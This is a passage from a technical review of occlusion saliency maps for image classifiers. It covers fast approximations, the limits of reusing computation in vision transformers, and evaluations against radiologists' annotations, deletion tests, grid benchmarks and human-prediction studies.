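The default settings (a fine stride of 4, r = 0.25 and a threefold saving) give a coarse stride of about 14 pixels. By the earlier rule for strides, a 16-pixel patch is certain to hide an object completely only if it is at most 3 pixels wide, so the refinement can miss a larger object. Nakandala and colleagues acknowledge that the method can misidentify the interesting regions when the coarse stride is large.

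#### How similar are the approximate maps?

The target of 0.9 applies only to the cap. Nakandala, Nagrecha and colleagues report the similarity (SSIM) with VGG16 for three sample images, one from each collection. It was between 0.89 and 0.95 with the cap at 0.5, and between 0.59 and 0.83 after they added the coarse pass.

Those last values are about as low as the averages of 0.62 to 0.82 that Bansal and colleagues found when they compared maps with very different patch sizes, though the comparison is rough because the images and networks differ. Some of the loss is harmless, since the method deliberately leaves the unrefined part of the map coarse and SSIM counts that part too. But the maps computed fastest can differ visibly from the exact ones, and three images are too few to show whether the strongest region usually stays in place. Nakandala, Nagrecha and colleagues warn that badly chosen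 settings can lead to misleading explanations.

An approximate map is suitable for a first look at many images. For a map used as evidence, it is safer to use the exact version or, on hardware where reuse saves little, to recompute the map in full.

### Why vision transformers allow less reuse

In a convolutional network, the effect of occluding part of the image spreads outward over many layers, whereas in a standard vision transformer it reaches every token in the first layer. Each transformer layer has an attention step that updates every token with a mixture of the other tokens' contents, weighted by their calculated relevance to it. If the occluding patch alters one token, the mixture changes for all the others, and the rest of the network has to process them all again.

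If a 16-pixel patch covers exactly one of ViT-B/16's 196 tokens, a program could reuse the calculations that prepare the other 195 tokens for the first attention step. This would save about a quarter of the work in the first of 12 layers, or roughly 2% of the whole pass. The same patch on VGG-16 allowed a saving of 85%. In transformers where each token exchanges information only with its neighbours, the changed region would spread more gradually.

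A program might still save time by ignoring tokens that have hardly changed. The result would then be approximate, and the size of the error would depend on how later layers use those tokens. *ToFe* (2025), which presents a method for speeding up ordinary classification, gives an example of the risk. In a photograph of a rabbit, the animal's body received little attention in the network's second and fifth blocks but more in the ninth. Discarding those tokens early would have removed information the network needed later, so *ToFe* sets unimportant tokens aside and brings them back when needed. It does this within one run on one image, and does not reuse results between patch positions.

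No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured a faster way to compute exact occlusion maps for vision transformers. The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer positions. A 16-pixel patch that moves in steps of 16 pixels, aligned with the tokens, has 196 positions on a 224-pixel image, compared with 2,809 in steps of 4 pixels. The map is coarse, but each value comes from hiding one whole token.

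### Replacing passes with averages and gradients

Zhou and Kainz reduced the number of passes that prediction difference analysis needs at each position from ten to one. They filled the patch once, with the average content that the neighbouring pixels predict. The network's prediction for this average equals the average of its predictions for the separate samples only if the network is linear, but they argue that the error is small when the samples at a position produce similar values inside the network. They measured the error with AlexNet at one position in each of 200 images, using 500 samples as the reference, and it was close to zero for more than half of the images.

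The method was about ten times as fast, as expected, and the maps looked cleaner. With only a few samples, the result at a single position fluctuated strongly. The finished maps of Zintgraf and colleagues may still have changed little beyond ten samples because each pixel's value averages up to 100 overlapping patches, which evens out much of the fluctuation.

Going further, Zhou and Kainz replaced all the occluded passes with a gradient. The gradient lists how fast the score changes as each pixel changes slightly, and the program obtains it for all pixels with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. If gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i and x′ᵢ its value after covering, then

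drop ≈ Σ gᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), summed over the pixels in the patch.

This is the formula for a linear score with the gradient in place of the weights. It needs no further passes for other patch sizes, strides or occluder values, so a full comparison of settings takes little extra computation. But that comparison would reveal little about the classifier, because all the maps come from the same gradients. A larger patch only adds up more of them, so a single error can make a region stand out at every patch size.

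The approximation is accurate for small changes, but covering a patch is usually a large change. The table compares the approximation with the true drop for the two-cue classifiers and the two-class probabilities from earlier. A and B are cue strengths between 0 and 1, and both start at 1.

| Case | True drop | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough (score A + B − AB), patch hides both | 1 | 0 |
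| Both cues are needed (score AB), patch hides both | 1 | 2 |
| Probability 0.99995, patch lowers the logit difference by 4 | 0.0024 | 0.0002 |
| Probability 0.881, patch lowers the logit difference by 4 | 0.762 | 0.420 |

Using logits instead of probabilities fixes the last two cases but not the others. Redundant cues cause the most serious failure, because the gradient estimate stays at zero even for a patch large enough to hide both cues.

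Zhou and Kainz compared the gradient version with their one-pass-per-position method on five photographs, using VGG16. They found the gradient version picked out some important features but was too noisy to interpret, and they concluded that the loss of quality would limit its use. They judged the maps by eye and did not measure how far the estimated drops were from the real ones.

Anyone using the gradient estimate can measure its error for a particular image by placing the patch at 100 random positions and comparing the real drops with the estimates. The positions have to be random because choosing those with the highest estimates would leave out regions where the gradient underestimates the drop.

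## Tests against annotations, other methods and human users

Comparing an estimated map with the exact one shows how much error a shortcut adds, but not whether the exact map is any good. Some researchers test this by comparing the map with regions people outlined. Others remove pixels in the order the map ranks them and record how quickly the class score falls. A few show maps to people and measure how well they can then predict the classifier's answers.

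These tests can give conflicting results for the same map. Suppose a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow behind the animal. A correct map marks the snow, so it matches an outline of the animal poorly, even though a person would need to see the snow to predict the classifier's output. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* describes the usual automatic measures as proxies, because there is no established dataset of correct heatmaps to compare with.

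### Does the map mark what people marked?

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area inside both regions divided by the area inside at least one of them. Identical regions score 1 and separate regions score 0. A heatmap has no outline, so the researcher has to choose a threshold to define its region before computing IoU. The pointing game's hit rate needs no threshold because it uses only the map's highest point.

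A map can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) shows a heatmap for fluid around a lung that scores a hit despite an IoU of only 0.078. It also shows a radiologist's outline of another condition that counts as a miss despite an IoU of 0.682, because the single point chosen to represent the condition was outside the correct region.

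Occlusion maps are especially likely to get a low IoU, because the patch size and threshold can lower it even when the map locates the object correctly. In the earlier example, a 10-pixel object affected 24 positions per axis under a 15-pixel patch. If the threshold keeps all of them, the IoU is 100/576, or 0.17. If it keeps only the 6 positions per axis where the patch hides the whole object, the IoU is 36/100, or 0.36. Both regions are centred exactly on the object.

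#### Ten conditions on chest X-rays

Saporta and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods, including occlusion, on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten conditions, and their outlines were treated as the correct answers. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same conditions, and their agreement with the correct answers was the human benchmark. The researchers scored only X-rays on which the classifier had correctly detected the condition, so that classification errors would not affect the comparison.

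The study tested Grad-CAM and two other methods on three network designs, but tested occlusion only on DenseNet121. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally located the conditions best, and all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The detailed comparison with the radiologists covers only Grad-CAM, so its numbers are at most a rough guide to how occlusion would do.

On average, Grad-CAM's IoU was 24.0% worse than the radiologists' in the published version of the study and 26.6% worse in the July 2022 preprint. In the preprint, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 29.4% worse than theirs. The results varied widely by condition. Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% worse for lung lesions but 56.1% better for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung.

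The classifier detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but its heatmaps for these devices had an IoU of only 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.357. This may be because a classifier can recognise a device from a short piece of it, while a radiologist outlines the whole device. A heatmap could then score badly even if it correctly showed which pixels the classifier relied on.

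Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on conditions that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places on the same X-ray. Blurring and redundant cues could make such conditions hard for occlusion too, but the benchmark doesn't test this. Saporta and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell whether poor overlap comes from the heatmap method or the classifier. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, a news article about the study, oversimplifies the evidence by treating the result as a judgment of heatmaps alone.

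Each classifier in the benchmark was an ensemble of 30 networks. Grad-CAM maps from a single network had a lower IoU than those from the ensemble on all ten conditions. An occlusion map of one network may therefore match annotations less well than the benchmark suggests.

The more recent *MedicalPatchNet* uses the same annotations to apply the hit-rate test to a classifier that scores an image square by square and uses those scores for both its answer and its heatmap. The classifier's average AUROC on the ten conditions was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a standard network. A classifier with a built-in map therefore need not be less accurate, at least by this measure.

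#### Small samples and missing annotations

*Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* compares occlusion maps with radiologists' judgments on 20 images from 20 lung-cancer screening cases. The researchers note that the method was feasible because there were so few images, but such a small sample gives only a rough estimate of agreement. If the true agreement rate were 70%, estimates from 20 images would typically be off by about 10 percentage points.

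Where there are no annotations, researchers sometimes test the maps against one another. *Explainable Breast Cancer Detection Using Hierarchical Multi-Scale and Edge-Aware Transformer Networks* includes occlusion maps made with a stride of 22 pixels. Not all of its datasets had expert outlines of the lesions, so the researchers measured how consistent and how concentrated their heatmaps were. Consistent, concentrated maps can still be wrong, as they would be if the classifier relied on a label in the corner of every scan and the maps highlighted that label.

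### High overlap without reliance

Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, tested directly whether overlap shows what a model uses. Their models used ultrasound clips of the heart to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Experts had outlined the ventricle in two frames of each clip.

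Han and Kim divided each frame into a 7 × 7 grid instead of sliding a patch across it. They replaced the cells that contained the ventricle with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound image, then did the same to a control area of the same size and compared how much each replacement changed the prediction. Finally, they replaced the cells outside the ventricle that the heatmap had marked. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM for the convolutional network and from a method that combines gradients with attention for the transformer.

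| | Transformer (VideoMAE) | Convolutional network (R(2+1)D) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the ventricle, relative to random maps | 3.55 times | 4.20 times |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to the control area | 2.0 times | 6.0 times |
| Clips where replacing neither the ventricle nor the marked area moved the prediction | 62% | 13% |
| Overlap in those clips, relative to random maps | 3.39 times | 2.42 times |
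| AUROC of overlap for finding clips where the model depends on the ventricle | 0.515 | 0.666 |

The two models' overlap scores differ by only 18%, but the relative effects of replacing the ventricle differ by a factor of three. For the transformer, overlap was nearly as high in the clips where replacing the ventricle had no detectable effect as it was overall. With an AUROC of 0.515, overlap is barely better than chance at predicting whether the transformer needed the ventricle in a particular clip.

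Each model had its own heatmap method, so part of the difference in overlap may come from the methods. The 62% should also be read with some caution, because replacing the ventricle and the marked area separately cannot detect redundancy between them.

The answer also depended on how many frames Han and Kim changed. When they replaced the ventricle in all 32 frames, the transformer's prediction moved twice as far as when they replaced the control area, which supports the conclusion that the model used the ventricle. When they replaced the ventricle only in the two frames that the experts had outlined, the prediction moved by 1.73 percentage points, against 1.82 for the control area, and neither replacement had a detectable effect in 95% of clips. The two-frame test alone would suggest that the model ignored the ventricle.

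Han and Kim explain that the model can recover the information from the 30 frames left intact. Here the redundant cues are spread over time instead of space. An occlusion map of a video would have the same problem if its box covered only a few frames, so the box's length in frames matters as much as its width.

Two other choices in their procedure would improve tests of occlusion maps. They measured the chance level by scoring random maps instead of assuming it equals the ventricle's share of the image. They also repeated the random replacements in two independent batches and found reliabilities of 0.90 to 0.98, so the particular random draw had little effect on the result.

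### Does the map mark what the classifier uses?

The deletion score is the area under a curve that plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed. For example, suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 as each successive quarter of the pixels is removed. If straight lines connect these points, the area is 0.25. The insertion score is the area under the matching curve for added pixels.

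A deletion test does not restore the pixels it removes, so it can reveal redundant cues that an occlusion map missed. Because the map gives these cues low values, the test removes them late, and the probability stays high for longer than it would with a better ranking.

#### A test that favours its own replacement

Deletion tests and occlusion maps both have to replace the removed pixels with something. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues repeat an earlier criticism that deletion tests favour methods that use the same replacement as the test.

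A linear score with two pixels shows how strong this effect can be. Pixel A has value 0.9 and weight 1, and pixel B has value 0.2 and weight −1, so the intact score is 0.7. Covering A with black lowers the score by 0.9 and covering B raises it by 0.2, so an occlusion map made with black ranks A first. With white, covering A raises the score by 0.1 and covering B lowers it by 0.8, so the map ranks B first. The table gives each map's deletion score, where lower is better.

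| | Test replaces pixels with black | Test replaces pixels with white |
|---|---|---|
| Map made with black | 0.075 | 0.575 |
| Map made with white | 0.625 | 0.125 |

Each map scores much higher than the other when the test uses the replacement colour that the map was made with. Both maps are accurate for their own replacement, so these scores cannot show which is better in general. A fairer comparison would include a replacement that was not used to make either map.

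ROAR, another test that Colin and colleagues describe, retrains the classifier on the altered images after each round of pixel removal. This reduces the problem of off-distribution inputs, but the result then applies to the retrained classifier rather than the original one.

#### Occlusion as the reference for Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as the standard for judging their own method. They wanted a reference faithful to the network's behaviour near the original image and considered occlusion an obvious choice because it measures changes in the score directly. They computed the rank correlation between occlusion maps and five kinds of heatmap, averaged over 2,510 photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection.

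| Heatmap | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than the existing methods. The order of the correlations supports this conclusion, but all of them are low. At a correlation of 0.254, the ranking in one map accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

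Bansal and colleagues found that rank correlations were low between occlusion maps of the same photograph made with different patch sizes, so some of the disagreement between Grad-CAM and the reference occlusion map may come from the choice of patch size. Another patch size could even change how the methods rank. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse, so they may agree better with maps made with large patches.

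Comparing a heatmap with an occlusion map also cannot reveal errors in the occlusion map. If two cues are redundant, the occlusion map is blank at both, and a heatmap that correctly marks them scores lower. The correlation shows how well a fast method predicts the effect of covering one patch, which is narrower than showing what the network uses.

#### Grids with disconnected images

A more controlled test changes the network so that part of the image cannot affect the score. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) does this with grids of photographs. In its DiFull setting, the network's output for a class depends on only one photograph in the grid, so any importance that a heatmap gives to the other photographs for that class is certainly wrong.

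*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), the extended version of the study, describes the set-up in more detail. Each grid has two rows and two columns. For DiFull, the researchers put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. A heatmap method that marks everything resembling the class would mark both photographs, even though the output can depend on only one of them. The researchers made 1,000 such grids and evaluated two positions in each, which gives 2,000 heatmaps per method.

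Occlusion did well on DiFull because covering a disconnected photograph cannot change the output. Most of the methods that weight the activations in the network's last layer did worse on DiFull than on ordinary grids, because they marked both photographs of the repeated class. This is occlusion's clearest advantage in any of these tests.

A small error can remain at the borders between photographs, where the patch can hide part of the connected photograph and part of a disconnected one. If the software spreads each drop in score over the whole patch, then with a 29-pixel patch it can attribute part of the drop to pixels up to 28 pixels inside the disconnected photograph.

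The researchers also used ordinary grids, called GridPG, in which the network sees four photographs of different classes. The heatmap for each class should mark the photograph of that class. Occlusion did better when the researchers applied it to later layers of the network instead of the input image. Errors on GridPG are harder to interpret, because the network may actually use the other photographs, for example as evidence against a class.

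DiFull tests only for false credit, not for whether a map misses evidence in the connected photograph. Missed evidence is the more likely error when cues are redundant or the patch is too small.

#### The augmentation-based variant

Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023), in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, tried to reduce the effect of off-distribution inputs by combining occlusion with augmentations, the random changes of colour or position that are common in training. Their method, OSA-DAS, works in four steps:

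1. Make 32 altered copies of the intact image, run them through the network, and store the list of feature values that it computes just before its final classification.
2. Find the main directions in which these lists vary.
3. Cover a 64-pixel square, make altered copies of the occluded image, and find the main directions again.
4. Measure how far the two sets of directions differ, and assign the difference to the covered square.

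They compared this with a plain sliding patch on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Besides deletion and insertion, they introduced minimal size, the share of pixels that must be revealed, in the map's order, for the network's features to nearly match those of the intact image (lower is better). Their overall score is insertion minus deletion, divided by minimal size. Averaged over three networks, the plain map was slightly better on deletion (0.328 against 0.331) and insertion (0.549 against 0.539), while their variant was better on minimal size (0.231 against 0.251) and the overall score (0.901 against 0.880).

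The averages hide a split between the networks. The last column applies the overall formula to the scores for each network separately.

| Network and map | Minimal size | Deletion | Insertion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain | 0.255 | 0.278 | 0.456 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50, variant | 0.137 | 0.291 | 0.530 | 1.74 |
| ViT-B, plain | 0.343 | 0.295 | 0.521 | 0.66 |
| ViT-B, variant | 0.346 | 0.311 | 0.507 | 0.57 |
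| Swin-V2, plain | 0.155 | 0.410 | 0.670 | 1.68 |
| Swin-V2, variant | 0.210 | 0.387 | 0.579 | 0.91 |

The variant's advantage comes entirely from ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The plain map scores better overall on both transformers, so these results do not support a general claim that the variant is more faithful.

The settings of the plain map are also unclear. The main text gives both methods the same square size, which would be 64 pixels, but the appendix gives the plain patch as 32 pixels with a stride of 1 and about 9,216 positions. On a 224-pixel image, those settings would produce 37,249 positions; a stride of 2 would come much closer to the stated number. Since patch size alone can change deletion and insertion scores, small differences between the methods are hard to interpret without the exact settings.

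Deletion and insertion can also rank methods in opposite orders. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients had a much better deletion score than plain occlusion (0.086 against 0.278) but a much worse insertion score (0.248 against 0.456). Valois and colleagues explain that maps that pick out important single pixels score well on deletion, while maps that highlight connected regions score well on insertion. An occlusion map always spreads its values over an area, so it should tend to do better on insertion whatever the classifier relies on.

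### Does the map help a person predict the classifier?

Colin and colleagues tested how well people understood a classifier by asking them to predict its answers on new images, including its mistakes. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. After screening, about 240 remained for each of three datasets, divided into eight groups of about 30. Six groups saw heatmaps, each from a different method, one saw no heatmaps, and one saw a map of visually striking regions unrelated to the classifier.

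Each person completed three sessions. In each one, they studied five images with the classifier's answers, and seven of the groups also saw heatmaps. Everyone then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without heatmaps. Hiding the heatmaps during the test matters because they could give away the answer without teaching people anything about the classifier.

The datasets covered different uses of a heatmap:

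- **Huskies and wolves:** the classifier relied on the background, and participants had to discover this bias.
- **Leaves:** the classifier separated two plant families that are hard for laypeople to tell apart.
- **Foxes:** a ResNet-50 often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and participants had to work out when it would be wrong.

The usefulness score is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without heatmaps, combined over the three sessions. A score above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

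| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Occlusion maps helped people discover the background bias. In the last session, participants who had seen them predicted 78.1% of the answers correctly, compared with 62.9% for participants without heatmaps. The improvement over the three sessions was statistically significant (p = 0.01), as it was for Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad.

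For the leaves, Integrated Gradients' score of 1.11 was significant, while occlusion's score of 1.10 was not. With only about 30 people per group, a difference of 0.01 is too small to justify preferring either method. The occlusion result is better treated as inconclusive than as evidence that the method failed.

None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what about it matters. If the map marks the ears of both kinds of fox, a person still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. The highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike in the fox photographs than in the other datasets, which supports this explanation, but the comparison covers only three datasets, which also differ in other ways.

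The plain gradient was among the worst methods when the evidence was a snowy background, which is large, and among the best when it was the veins and edge of a leaf, which are fine details. This suggests that different methods suit evidence of different sizes. A direct test for occlusion would show maps of the same images to several groups of users, with a different patch size for each group.

#### Ratings and predictions measure different things

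Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 workers heatmaps from two networks that had given the same correct answer and asked them to rate which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. The more accurate network scored 1.27 on average with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. The study shows that heatmaps can shift people's trust toward the more accurate network, but not that the workers understood what either network was doing. It did not include occlusion maps.

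In experiments by Colin and colleagues, measures of faithfulness predicted poorly how useful a method was to people. Methods with better deletion scores were, if anything, slightly less useful. Colin and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen in which agreement with human annotations did not predict how much heatmaps helped people make decisions.

These results conflict because they address three different questions. Grad-CAM generally matched radiologists' outlines better than occlusion did, and it had the higher usefulness score for the biased wolf classifier. But most methods of its type wrongly marked disconnected photographs in the grid test, where occlusion did well. A doctor trying to find a lesion, an engineer looking for a background bias and a researcher checking whether a region can affect the output could each reasonably choose a different method.

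The participants in the prediction study were laypeople who spent about five to eight minutes on the task. Colin and colleagues caution that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. Someone who knows that a blank region on an occlusion map can contain redundant cues might get more from the map, but that would need a separate test.
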